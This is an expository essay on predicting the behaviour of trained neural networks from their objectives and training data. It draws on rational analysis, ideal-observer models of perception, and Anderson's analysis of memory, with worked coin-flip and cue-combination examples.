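# Predicting Trained Networks from Their Objectives: Lessons from Rational Analysis and Ideal-Observer Models

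## What does it mean to predict a system from what it was optimized for?

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the network examples, scoring its outputs, and adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The resulting network often works very well, but the people who built it usually can't tell from the weights what it will do with a new input. They do know the scoring rule and where the examples came from. In objective-based prediction, they use this knowledge to work out what behavior would earn the best possible score on examples like those, and they expect the trained network to behave that way, or nearly so.

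Psychology has an earlier version of this shortcut. Around 1990, John R. Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed predicting human memory and reasoning by asking what would be optimal for the problems people face in their environment. He called the method rational analysis. It does not consider the brain at all, and whether it works has to be tested, both for people and for networks.

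### Prediction without looking inside

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon (1996) illustrates the general idea with Arctic animals. Someone who knows hardly any biology can still guess that most of them will be white, given that the ground is snowy and the animals hunt one another by sight. Similarly, economists assume that a firm maximizes profit and predict how it will change its prices under a new sales tax, without studying who in the firm decides what. Simon also saw that this approach has limits. A bridge under ordinary traffic can be treated as just a flat surface for vehicles, but the strength of its materials begins to matter when it is overloaded.

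The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of prediction the design stance. It predicts what a thing will do from what it is for, ignoring what it is made of. His example in *True Believers* (1981) is an alarm clock. Almost anyone can look at the dial and predict when the clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But this method predicts only the behavior that the designer intended, so predicting what the clock would do if someone pumped it full of liquid helium requires physics.

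A trained network has no design to consult in the way a clock does, because engineers choose its purpose and training determines the rest. The chess computer in Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a closer match. Dennett observed that the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the code, and that a human opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the program to play it. This prediction assumes that the machine functions as designed and that the design is optimal, and it fails if either assumption is false. It can also fail because several moves are equally good or because the human can't find the best one. Dennett counted this as a separate stance, the intentional stance, because it treats the machine as if it had goals and information. Objective-based prediction also assumes optimality, but it doesn't have to attribute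 beliefs or desires to the system.

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the vision researcher David Marr (1982) argued that an information-processing device needs explaining at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because shoppers expect an empty basket to cost nothing, the total to stay the same however the goods are ordered or split into two piles, and returning an item to cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the numbers are written and which procedure combines them, such as adding from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. Marr mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran an unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

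The levels constrain each other only loosely, so one can know a good deal about the computational level and nothing about the other two. Some facts can't be predicted from the computational level alone. For example, no analysis of what vision is for would have predicted the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb, because it depends on the physical mechanism of vision. For networks, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the computational level is the natural place to begin, because people wrote the training objective and so understand it far better than anything else about the system.

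Marr's collaborator Tomaso Poggio later thought the scheme had left out learning and evolution. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) put them above the computational level. He reasoned that someone who knows how to make a machine learn a skill can reproduce the skill without understanding the resulting algorithm. This fairly describes how engineers now build networks, though in the same note he dismissed deep networks as probably a distraction.

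### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The objective is the quantity that training pushes a network to minimize (a loss) or maximize (a reward). The training distribution is the source of the examples, including how often each kind appears. Both matter, because a network that learns from newspapers and one that learns from chess records can have the same objective and little else in common.

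The usual objective for networks that make predictions is log loss. The network assigns a probability to each thing that might come next, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits for 0.9, and about 6.6 bits for 0.01. The penalty for a whole sequence is the sum of the penalties at each step.

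Suppose a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time. Under log loss, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.72 bits per flip. One that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that always gives 0.99 averages 1.34 bits because its loss on the occasional tail is so large. No other fixed forecast has a lower average loss than 0.8. Minimizing log loss therefore moves a predictor toward the true frequencies. A predictor that matches them, and so has the lowest expected loss on the training distribution, is called loss-optimal.

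The right frequency is often uncertain, and estimating it then requires a prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned to the hypotheses before seeing the evidence. For a coin, the prior could be how common each kind of coin is.

Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture and training procedure favors one solution over others that the data support equally well. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) has a number puzzle that shows why it is needed. The formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 for t = 1 to 4, but 29 for t = 5, so the first four numbers fit 5 and 29 equally well as the next number. Nearly everyone answers 5, and that preference can't have come from the four numbers. A network in the same position also has to produce some answer, and its objective won't determine which.

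Anderson held that three things characterize the problem a mind solves: its goal, its environment, and its computational limits. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) match these to a network's training task, training distribution, and architecture. For a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the task is to predict the next word, the distribution is Internet text, and the architecture is usually a transformer, a standard design for processing sequences.

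They add that each of the three can cause trouble when a system does something other than what shaped it, and they illustrate this with the human body. The spine evolved for walking on four legs, so the change of task to walking on two gives people back pain. A taste for fat made sense where fat was scarce but does harm where fatty food is easy to get. The blind spot in each eye comes from the eye's architecture, specifically the way the optic nerve leaves the retina.

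Anderson's rational analysis predicts behavior from a system's goals, environment and computational limits. For a trained network, the counterparts are the objective, the training data and the architecture. The environment is usually easier to specify for a network, because its developers can inspect the training data, whereas Anderson had to guess at the environment to which human memory had adapted. But architecture is a poor substitute for computational limits. Two networks with the same architecture can behave differently because one trained for longer or on more examples, and the three factors leave no obvious place for that.

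### Ten heads in a row

A small example shows how much a network's behavior can depend on the training distribution when the objective is held fixed. Suppose a network is trained under log loss to predict each flip in a sequence of coin flips from the earlier ones. Each sequence comes from a new coin with a fixed bias (its chance of landing heads). After training, the network receives ten heads in a row. What probability should it give to another head?

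The prediction depends on how the coins' biases were distributed in training. Suppose first that they were spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), which examines transformers as predictors of this kind, gives the exact formulas. The probability of a particular sequence with h heads and t tails is h! × t! / (h + t + 1)!, which is 1/11 for ten heads and 1/12 for eleven. Dividing the second by the first gives 11/12, or about 0.92, as the chance that an eleventh head follows the first ten. In general, the chance that the next flip is heads is (h + 1) / (h + t + 2), which is the fraction of heads after adding one head and one tail to the counts. This is known as Laplace's rule of succession.

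Now suppose that every training coin had a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance. A head is four times as likely from a 0.8 coin as from a 0.2 coin, so after ten heads the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, that the coin is a 0.8 coin. But a 0.8 coin still lands tails a fifth of the time, so the best forecast is 0.80, and more heads won't raise it.

Both answers come from a Bayesian predictor, which averages over the possible coins, weighting each by its probability given the prior and the flips so far. No other predictor has a lower expected log loss. The prior here is the distribution of the training coins, and nobody had to build it into the network. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) includes a more extreme case, a single coin of bias 0.2, where the best predictor gives heads a probability of 0.2 every time, regardless of the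 earlier flips.

| Heads so far, no tails | Biases spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Biases of 0.2 or 0.8 | One coin of bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The first two kinds of training give nearly identical forecasts for the first few flips, so a short test could easily fail to distinguish them. The wrong forecast also adds little to the loss. On coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, answering 0.92 after ten heads adds about 0.1 bits of loss compared with answering 0.80, and only about one sequence in nineteen opens with ten heads. Averaged over all sequences, the difference is about 0.005 bits, so training gives the network little incentive to learn the right answer. A network could come very close to the lowest possible loss and still be noticeably wrong after ten heads.

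### Best at what?

"The optimum" can mean the lowest loss on the training examples, the lowest expected loss on the distribution they came from, or the behavior the designer wanted. People easily confuse these meanings, and the coin example shows how much they can differ.

A training set might contain 1,000 sequences of eleven flips each, from coins with evenly spread biases. Any particular order of five heads and five tails has a 1 in 2,772 chance of opening a sequence, so most such orders never appear in the set. If one appears once and is followed by a tail, the lowest training loss requires complete certainty that a tail follows that order, while the lowest expected loss on the distribution requires a forecast of one half. *Learning Universal Predictors (2024)* states that, in general, loss on a finite sample is lowest when the predictor reproduces the sample's own frequencies, provided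 that the network can represent them. A big enough network can do this by memorizing the sample, which is rarely the goal. The gap between the two forecasts shrinks as the set grows, and it matters much less if the training program draws new sequences at every step, since there is then no fixed set to memorize. For orders that never appeared, the training loss on the eleventh flip provides no information, so the forecast depends on the network's inductive bias.

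What a system was optimized for can also differ from what its designer wanted. Suppose the designer wanted a forecaster for the coins in people's pockets, but trained it on coins with evenly spread biases because they were easy to simulate. Pocket coins are very nearly fair, so after ten heads the useful forecast is close to 0.5, while the loss-optimal predictor gives 0.92. Training hasn't failed, and more of it wouldn't help, because the designer chose the wrong coins to train on. As McCoy and colleagues note, language models raise the same issue on a much larger scale, because people ask them to translate sentences or write programs when they were trained to predict the next word.

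Predicting a network from its objective mainly means predicting that it will come close to minimizing the expected loss over the distribution its training data came from. A network that misses this minimum may have overfit its training sample, or it may never have come close to minimizing the loss on either the sample or the distribution, and the two problems have different remedies. People who say a network "failed" often mean that it fell short of its designer's hopes, which may be true even if the prediction was right.

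### What an optimum is good for

Even with the right optimum in hand, there are different things to do with it, and they need different amounts of evidence.

The least demanding way to use an optimal solution is as a standard for comparison, since this doesn't require the system to be anywhere near optimal. Ku and colleagues recommend comparing language models with Bayesian solutions partly because the departures show which behavior needs explaining at some other level. They report, for instance, that the probabilities GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023) gave to logically related events systematically failed to add up as probability theory requires. Probability theory was useful for finding this pattern even though it described the model's judgments poorly.

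Forecasting a system's behavior from its objective requires the system to be close to the optimum, at least in the respect that matters. In *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, Anderson assumes that the mind always optimizes the adaptation of behavior. He doesn't derive this from evolution, since in many cases evolution doesn't optimize, but treats it as a hypothesis to judge by how well its predictions turn out. The same approach seems right for networks. Training pushes toward lower loss, which is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it doesn't guarantee that a network gets close to the optimum. A limited forecast can still be useful. Nobody can compute the optimal predictor of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predict only that some tasks will be harder for a language model than others.

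The most ambitious use of the optimum is to explain the system, by claiming that it behaves as it does *because* that behavior is optimal for the task. Simon noticed that "white fur is best in the snow" doesn't explain white fur until one adds natural selection, or some other process that would have produced it. For a network, that process is training. The explanation doesn't require the network to carry out the optimal calculation. For example, a network could match Laplace's rule without adding one to any count. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a system of symbols and rules can help explain why a network behaves as it does even if the network only approximates that system by quite different means.

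But a match alone isn't enough for an explanation. If a network trained on coins with evenly spread biases gives a forecast of 0.92 after ten heads, the training coins may be the reason, or networks of that design may tend toward 0.92 after ten heads whatever coins they train on. Training the same design again on coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8 would test this. If the coins are the reason, and training gets close enough to the optimum, the forecast should drop to about 0.80.

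## How well have ideal observers predicted human perception?

Perception is one of the easiest places to test this kind of prediction on people, because the experimenter makes the stimuli. A researcher who flashes patterns on a screen knows how often each pattern appears, how much noise it contains and which answers count as correct, and can therefore calculate how well anyone could do. In vision research, an "ideal observer" is a theoretical device that does a perceptual task as well as the available information allows. It still makes errors, because that information is often too poor to settle the answer.

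### Building an ideal observer

To build an ideal observer, a researcher specifies the stimuli and their frequencies, the noise that corrupts them, and the task. The frequencies supply the prior. The noise determines the likelihood, which is the probability of the observer's internal response given each possible stimulus. The task determines the loss, which is how bad each kind of mistake is. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, give the general rule for combining these into a decision. For each available answer, the observer multiplies the prior, the likelihood and the loss for every stimulus and adds up the products. It then chooses the answer with the lowest total. If all mistakes are equally bad, the observer chooses the most probable stimulus, which minimizes the average number of errors.

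Suppose a faint spot appears on half of the trials, and the observer has to report whether it was there. The internal response averages 0 without the spot and 2 with it, and in both cases is normally distributed across trials with a standard deviation of 1. Given a response of x, the odds that the spot was present are e^(2x − 2) to 1, which are even at x = 1. The ideal observer therefore reports a spot whenever the response exceeds 1, and it is wrong on 15.9 percent of trials.

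If the spot appears on 75 percent of trials instead, the prior odds of 3 to 1 lower the best cutoff to 0.45, and the error rate falls to 12.7 percent. Someone who kept the old cutoff would still be wrong on 15.9 percent of trials, but someone who moved it only halfway would be wrong on 13.4 percent. As with the coin forecasts after ten heads, behavior can differ visibly from the optimum and still perform almost as well.

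### Efficiency

People usually do worse than the ideal observer, and efficiency measures how much worse. It is often defined as the contrast the ideal observer needs to reach a given accuracy divided by the contrast a person needs, with the result squared. Someone who needs twice the contrast has an efficiency of 25 percent. The result is squared because averaging n independent samples improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n. An observer with half the ideal sensitivity therefore does as well as an ideal observer with a quarter of the samples.

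If a person's efficiency stays the same across many conditions, then measuring it in one condition predicts their performance in the others, because any change that makes the task harder for the ideal observer makes it harder for the person to the same degree. Constant efficiency would suggest that the person loses the same share of the information whatever the stimulus. It wouldn't show that the brain carries out the ideal calculation, since another procedure might lose the same share.

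Efficiency can vary with the task. In *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, Abbey and Eckstein (2014) had five people look for a faint blurred blob in four kinds of visual noise, ranging from fine-grained static to cloudy textures. When people knew where the blob would be and only had to report whether it was there, their average efficiency was between 35 and 59 percent, depending on the noise. When the blob was always present and they had to find it in a search area, efficiency was between 63 and 82 percent. In a follow-up, three of the same people had to decide whether there was a blob and also find it, and their efficiency was between 78 and 92 percent.

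Not knowing where to look raised the contrast that both people and the ideal observer needed, but by a smaller factor for people. Abbey and Eckstein take this to mean that people are well adapted to searching. Assuming that people would be only as efficient at searching as they were when they knew where to look would have badly underestimated them.

### Combining sight and touch

Someone judging the height of a ridge can look at it and feel it. Suppose both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, with standard deviations σ_V for sight and σ_T for touch. An average that gives sight a weight of w and touch a weight of 1 − w is also right on average, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is

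w²σ_V² + (1 − w)²σ_T².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the lowest variance:

w = σ_T² / (σ_V² + σ_T²) = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²).

Each cue gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance. With these weights, the combined variance is σ_V²σ_T² / (σ_V² + σ_T²), which is smaller than either cue's variance. A Bayesian calculation gives the same rule if the errors are normally distributed and all heights are equally likely beforehand.

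If sight has a typical error of 3 mm and touch one of 4 mm, an optimal observer gives sight a weight of 16/25, or 0.64, and touch a weight of 0.36. The combined variance is 9 × 16 / 25 = 5.76, so the combined error is 2.4 mm. A plain average of the two would have an error of 2.5 mm, so measuring precision alone would hardly distinguish an optimal observer from one that ignores reliability. Experimenters can learn more by making the two senses disagree and seeing which one the observer's judgment is closer to.

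In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, then at Berkeley, had four people judge the height of a virtual bar about 55 mm tall. The participants saw the bar in a mirror through stereo glasses and felt it between finger and thumb using two force-feedback devices. Ernst and Banks first tested each sense alone by asking which of two bars was taller. They made sight less reliable by scattering the image's dots in depth. The threshold was the height difference people needed to judge correctly 84 percent of the time. For touch, it was about 8.5 percent of the bar's height. For sight, it rose from 4 percent with no added scatter to 20 percent with the most scatter.

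Given these thresholds, the formula predicts that on trials with both senses, sight should get a weight of about 0.82 without noise and about 0.15 with the most noise. To measure the actual weights, Ernst and Banks set the seen and felt heights up to 6 mm apart and found which ordinary bar seemed equally tall. The weight on sight fell as the noise rose, much as predicted, and the thresholds for both senses together were also close to the predictions. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar was present. They got no feedback, and none of them noticed that the two heights differed.

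This result is striking because the predictions came entirely from the trials with one sense, with no fitting to the trials with both. However, the experiment was small, and the conflicts never exceeded 11 percent of the bar's height. Ernst and Banks suspected that with larger conflicts people might ignore one of the senses, which the simple rule doesn't allow.

### Predicting performance on new stimuli

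In the ridge experiment, the ideal observer was a formula for a weighted average. In *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*, Burge and Geisler (2015) built one for a much more complicated task, judging how fast an image moves across the retina. They took random patches from photographs of natural scenes and made them drift behind a small window at known speeds for about a quarter of a second. They then filtered the movies through a model of the eye based on known physiology, including its optics, the spacing and speed of its light receptors, and its adjustment to contrast.

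Burge and Geisler next looked for the features of the filtered movies that were most useful for estimating speed. A statistical procedure selected eight filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern in space and time. No single filter was very useful for estimating speed, because its response also depended on what the photograph showed, but the way the eight responses varied together depended on speed. From thousands of movies, they calculated how probable each combination of responses was at each speed. Their ideal observer picks the speed that makes the observed combination most probable. They built it without using any data on how people judge speed.

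Three people, two of them the authors, then judged which of two movies was faster. Each completed 3,500 trials and never saw the same movie twice. Their sensitivity was 0.50 to 0.64 times the ideal observer's, an efficiency of roughly 25 to 41 percent. The shortfall was nearly the same at all speeds. For each person, scaling down the ideal observer's sensitivity by a single factor accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance in sensitivity across all the combinations of speeds.

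Burge and Geisler then changed the stimuli to drifting striped patterns, which are commonly used in vision laboratories. Stripes vary less than patches of photographs do, so the ideal observer's thresholds dropped by about 30 percent. Human thresholds dropped by almost exactly the same amount. They had already estimated the efficiency from the natural movies, so they had nothing left to adjust. This match is strong evidence for the model because it could easily have been wrong about the stripes, while a theory that only summarized people's performance on the movies would have made no prediction about them.

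The ideal observer predicted how often people would be right at each speed much better than it predicted their choices on individual trials. When the two movies had the same speed, so that only their other features could affect the choice, the scaled-down model made the same choice on a repeat run only about 58 percent of the time, because of its internal noise. It matched a person's choice about 53 percent of the time, slightly better than chance.

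### Where people fall short

In visual search, people come fairly close to the ideal. Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, showed 30 people displays of four tilted ellipses and asked whether one of them was a target. Targets tended to tilt clockwise, and the other ellipses tended to tilt counterclockwise. In most conditions these tilts overlapped, so even perfect eyesight would have left some doubt. The displays lasted either 67 milliseconds or until the person answered. Across seven conditions, sensitivity averaged 18.1 percent below optimal, and there was no evidence that the shortfall depended on the display's noise or duration.

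This ideal observer had the same sensory noise as people, so sensory noise can't explain the gap. Stengård and van den Berg estimated that noise in a separate task with a single ellipse and used the estimates to constrain the Bayesian models. If the noise level had been free to vary, errors in decision making could have been mistaken for sensory noise. For brief displays, the best of 14 models was a Bayesian observer with random error and bias added to its final calculation. It did much better than the version without these flaws or any of the simple rules of thumb. For unlimited displays, a rule that uses only the most clockwise ellipse did about as well, if it also included random error. People were therefore not optimal, but a Bayesian observer with added error described them well.

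Earlier experiments had found that people needed thousands of trials to learn a prior with two peaks, but it was unclear whether they had trouble learning it or calculating with it. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, removed the need to learn the prior by showing it on the screen. Twenty-four people saw a row of a hundred dots representing children in a courtyard. One child, chosen at random, had thrown a ball, and the task was to find the thrower from where the ball landed. The thrower was more likely to be where the dots were crowded.

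People combined the dots and the ball roughly as they should, but with a good deal of error. They did about as well with two-peaked rows as with bell-shaped ones, which suggests that the earlier difficulty was in learning the prior. Acerbi and colleagues compared 24 models of the errors. In the best one, people misjudged the shape of the row, had somewhat wrong ideas of how reliable the throws were, made noisy decisions from the combined evidence, and occasionally lost track. Adding noise in seeing where the ball landed did not help explain the data.

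In other tasks, people seem to follow a different rule from the ideal observer. In *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration*, Zhou, Acerbi and Ma (2020) asked eight people whether two line segments, on either side of a gray strip, were parts of the same straight line. The segments appeared at four distances from the center of gaze, and vision is less precise farther out. An ideal observer tolerates a larger apparent difference in height between the segments when vision is less precise, by an amount that depends on the visual noise and the range of possible positions. Zhou and colleagues compared this observer with two others, one whose tolerance never changes and one whose tolerance increases linearly with the noise.

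The fixed tolerance fit worst because people did adjust for poor vision. But the straight-line rule scored 43.7 points higher than the Bayesian model (with a standard error of 13.3) at predicting answers left out of the fit. It also beat Bayesian models with mistaken beliefs about the noise, mistaken beliefs about the stimuli, or random error in the decision. Still, people got 95 to 96 percent as many answers right as an ideal observer with their eyesight would have. The ideal observer therefore predicted their accuracy well, even though a simpler rule better described their answers. People had received little feedback, so more training might have brought them closer to the Bayesian rule.

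The failure is more serious when there are several options. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments. In the first, 32 people saw 49 colored circles for half a second and had to name the most common color. One color had 16 circles and the other three had 11 each. People could choose any of the four colors in some blocks, while in others the options were narrowed to two after the circles had disappeared. Yeon and Rahnev used the four-way choices to estimate how strongly each color registered with each person, and then predicted the two-way choices.

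People who keep the evidence for all four colors should be able to compare any two of them afterwards, while people who keep only the color with the most evidence have to guess whenever it isn't one of the two options. The other experiments used six symbols, second guesses after a wrong answer, and dots moving in three directions.

| Yeon and Rahnev's experiments | Accuracy predicted from all the evidence | Accuracy predicted from the winner only | Actual accuracy |
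|---|---|---|---|
| Four colors, narrowed to two | 84.2% | 79.7% | 78.0% |
| Six symbols, narrowed to two | 77.5% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| Six symbols, second guess | 40.9% | 20.0% or 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Three directions, narrowed to two | 85.9% | 83.1% | 83.7% |

For second guesses, the lower figure assumes that people guess at random, and the higher figure assumes that they name a symbol they happen to remember from the display. In all four experiments, the model that kept all the evidence predicted better performance than people achieved. Yeon and Rahnev don't think that people keep only the winning option, since people plainly know which other colors were there. But much of the information the eyes take in seems to be lost by the time people need it to answer a new question.

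### The case against asking about optimality

By 2018, Rahnev and Denison had enough findings like these to sort them into eight classes, covering almost every kind of perceptual task. When one stimulus becomes more common, people usually shift their answers toward it, but not far enough. They adjust even less when one correct answer pays more than another. They also tend to spend so long on each decision that they earn less than they could in the time available. But when targets are rare and missing one would be disastrous, as in airport screening or mammography, even trained professionals stop looking too soon.

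Averages can hide such failures. Rahnev and Denison reanalyzed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a pattern tilted clockwise or counterclockwise, in four sessions of 480 trials each. Answers were significantly biased toward one direction in 57 of the 68 sessions, and people's biases were fairly stable from one session to the next. Opposite biases can cancel in the average, so a group can look unbiased even when nearly everyone in it is biased.

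The review doesn't show how often people are suboptimal, because its purpose was to collect cases in which they are. It also counts people as suboptimal whenever they depart from standard assumptions, such as that they care only about the payoffs the experimenter sets. Someone who dislikes being wrong may reasonably give up a little money to be right more often. Some of the failures may also occur because little is at stake. In the faint-spot example, moving the cutoff only halfway raised the error rate by less than one percentage point, a difference that a person learning from feedback would hardly notice.

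Rahnev and Denison concluded that researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build detailed models of how people decide, testing them across many tasks. The journal printed their article with 27 commentaries, and the commentators disagreed about what should replace the question. In *How did that individual make that perceptual decision?*, Booth (2019) argued that suboptimality needed no explanation and that general accounts of it across different tasks could never produce a theory of the mechanism. Another commentary defended optimality as a useful assumption that evolution supports. A third agreed that the question was badly posed but suggested that perceptual distortions might help the brain code information efficiently. The dispute reflected a broader criticism, made about reasoning as well as perception, that optimality models are flexible enough to fit any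 result.

Rahnev and Denison are right that the label "optimal" explains little. But an ideal observer can be useful even if nobody believes people are optimal, because it makes a prediction before anyone collects data. Burge and Geisler could work out what should happen with striped patterns before showing them to anyone. A model tuned to people's past choices in one task often can't make such predictions for another.

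### When one number is enough

Scaling down an ideal observer by a single number works if people lose the same share of the information in every condition. Adding noise inside the observer doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the stimulus has noise with a standard deviation of 3 and the observer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 4. The total standard deviation is 5, so sensitivity is 3/5 of the ideal and efficiency, the square of that ratio, is 36 percent. If the stimulus noise doubles to 6 while the internal noise stays at 4, the total is about 7.2 and efficiency rises to 69 percent. Efficiency stays constant only if the internal noise grows in proportion to the stimulus noise. The constant efficiency in the speed experiment was therefore an empirical finding about people.

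Scaling an ideal observer's efficiency doesn't help if people discard information that matters for one question and not for another. Yeon and Rahnev matched their model to each person's accuracy in the full choice, but it still overestimated accuracy in the narrowed choice. Lower efficiency also can't produce a consistent bias toward one side, like the one in most of the tilt sessions, because it makes answers less reliable without favoring either of them.

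Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, found a case in which people's behavior changed in the opposite direction from the ideal observer's. In the first two experiments, 40 people judged the average tilt of eight striped patches. Lowering the contrast of the patches and making their tilts more varied each reduced accuracy by about 12 percent. On some trials, people also saw a hint that was correct 75 percent of the time. An ideal observer relies more on the hint whenever its own evidence gets worse, whatever the reason.

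People did rely more on the hint when contrast was low, but when tilts varied, they relied on it less than in the easy condition. They were also more confident with varied tilts than with low contrast, although they made just as many mistakes. Herce Castañón and colleagues suggest that people allow for the noise in seeing each patch but are unaware of the noise they add when averaging different patches. A Bayesian model with this assumption reproduced the pattern. Even the adjustment for contrast may not be reliable. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports that decision cutoffs strayed further from optimal as contrast fell, in both autistic and non-autistic participants.

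A researcher who had tested only low contrast would have concluded that people rely on outside hints when their own evidence is poor, as they should. The researcher could not have learned from those data that the prediction fails for varied tilts. The accuracy scores would not have revealed the failure either, because they were the same in both conditions.

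## How well has rational analysis predicted memory and reasoning?

In a perception experiment, the researcher chooses the stimuli and can therefore calculate what an ideal observer would do with them. But to work out what an optimal memory would do, a researcher first has to find out what people need to remember in everyday life, and rational analysis is a procedure for doing this.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists six steps:

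1. State exactly what the mind is trying to achieve.
2. Build a formal model of the environment that shaped it.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
4. Work out the best behavior, given the first three steps.
5. Compare that behavior with the published experiments.
6. If they disagree, revise the assumptions and start again.

In the fifth step, the researcher compares the predictions with experiments that other people have already run, and in the sixth, the researcher may change the assumptions if the match is poor. Someone could complete all six steps without predicting any result that psychologists didn't already have, so it matters a lot whether the researchers knew the result when they made the prediction.

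### Why an optimal memory forgets

Anderson began with memory. His main reason, given in *Memory* (1990), was that psychologists had proposed one mechanism after another, several of them his own, while taking it almost for granted that there was no reason why memory works as it does.

People forget because they have far too many memories to keep all of them easy to retrieve. The best arrangement gives people the quickest access to the memories they are most likely to need. Anderson called the probability that a person will need a particular memory at a given moment the memory's "need probability".

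Suppose the mind considers memories one at a time, from the highest need probability to the lowest. Considering a memory has a cost C, and finding the right one brings a gain G. A memory with need probability p is worth considering only if pG is greater than C. If the gain is 50 times the cost, the search should stop when p falls below 0.02, and the person fails to recall any memory less likely to be needed than that. The one-at-a-time search mainly simplifies the mathematics. Anderson preferred a version in which the mind works on many memories at once and gives more resources to those more likely to be needed.

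This scheme connects need probability to speed and accuracy, which psychologists usually measure. The mathematics is simpler with need odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the need probability. Most memories have need odds close to zero and a few have much higher odds, just as most words are rare and a few are very common. Suppose the number of memories with odds q is proportional to q^(−k). Before the search reaches a memory with odds q, it has to go through every memory with higher odds, and the number of these is proportional to q^(−(k − 1)). A typical value of k for lopsided distributions like this is 2, in which case halving a memory's need odds doubles its retrieval time.

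The stopping rule alone is too sharp to predict recall accuracy, since it implies that people always recall what is above the cutoff and never recall what is below it. If the mind's estimates of the need odds contain random error, recall instead becomes gradually more likely as the need odds rise. With a suitable form of error, the odds of recall are proportional to the need odds raised to a fixed power.

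If need odds fall as a power function of time, and performance is a power function of need odds, then performance should also fall as a power function of time. Its exponent can differ from that of need odds, so the analysis predicts the shape of the forgetting curve but not how fast people forget.

### Headlines, parents and mail

In 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published measurements of his own forgetting. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and recorded how much work he saved when he learned them again. Anderson and Schooler's *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991) fitted his savings with the power function 47.56 × T^(−0.126), where T is the delay in hours. This gives savings of about 48 percent after an hour, 32 percent after a day and 21 percent after 31 days. Each doubling of the delay reduces the remaining savings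 by about 8 percent. An exponential curve, in which savings fall by the same share every hour, fits these data badly, although many psychologists had expected one.

A rational analysis of the curve has to show that the need for a memory falls off in the same way. Anderson's first attempt, in 1989, used a mathematical model of library loans and computer files. But patterns of library borrowing may not match people's need for memories, and Herbert Simon objected that the predictions depended on extra assumptions in the model of the environment. Anderson and Lael Schooler, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon, therefore replaced the model with measurements.

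Anderson and Schooler used two years of *New York Times* headlines, recorded speech to children, and almost five years of Anderson's email. A reader who sees "Qaddafi" in a headline has to recall who that is, a child has to recall what a spoken word means, and Anderson had to recall something about whoever had written to him. In each source, they took a window of 100 days (or 100 utterances) and tested how well it predicted what would appear next. For example, "Reagan" appeared on 52 days of one window, so they could count how many of the words that appeared on 52 days appeared again on day 101.

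| Source | Chance of appearing next, after 20 appearances in the last 100 | Exponent for time since last appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 20% | 0.73 |
| Speech to children | 15% | 0.77 |
| Electronic mail | 18% | 0.83 |

In all three sources, an item's chance of appearing again was proportional to its past frequency. For speech and mail, the chance was somewhat below the past rate because new words and correspondents kept turning up. The odds also fell as a power function of time, and an exponential curve again failed to fit. With an exponent of 0.73, doubling the time since a word last appeared cuts its odds of appearing today by about 40 percent.

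The most interesting match concerns spacing. In a 1976 experiment, people studied each item twice. They did better on items studied twice in quick succession if the test came soon, and on items studied far apart if it came much later. If memories simply faded, wider spacing should hurt recall, because it makes the first study occasion older. Words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days showed the same reversal in their chance of appearing again, and so did the speech and the mail. A plausible reason is that a word that appears twice in one week and then vanishes probably belonged to a brief news story, while one that appears twice a month apart is more likely to return. Anderson and Schooler argued that no existing theory of memory had produced the effects of practice, delay and spacing together in the right mathematical form.

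This is good evidence that memory suits its environment, with two reservations. One is that doubling the delay reduces the need odds of a headline word by about 40 percent but Ebbinghaus's savings by only 8 percent. The two measures use different scales, and the theory permits different exponents, but allowing different exponents also makes the theory easier to satisfy.

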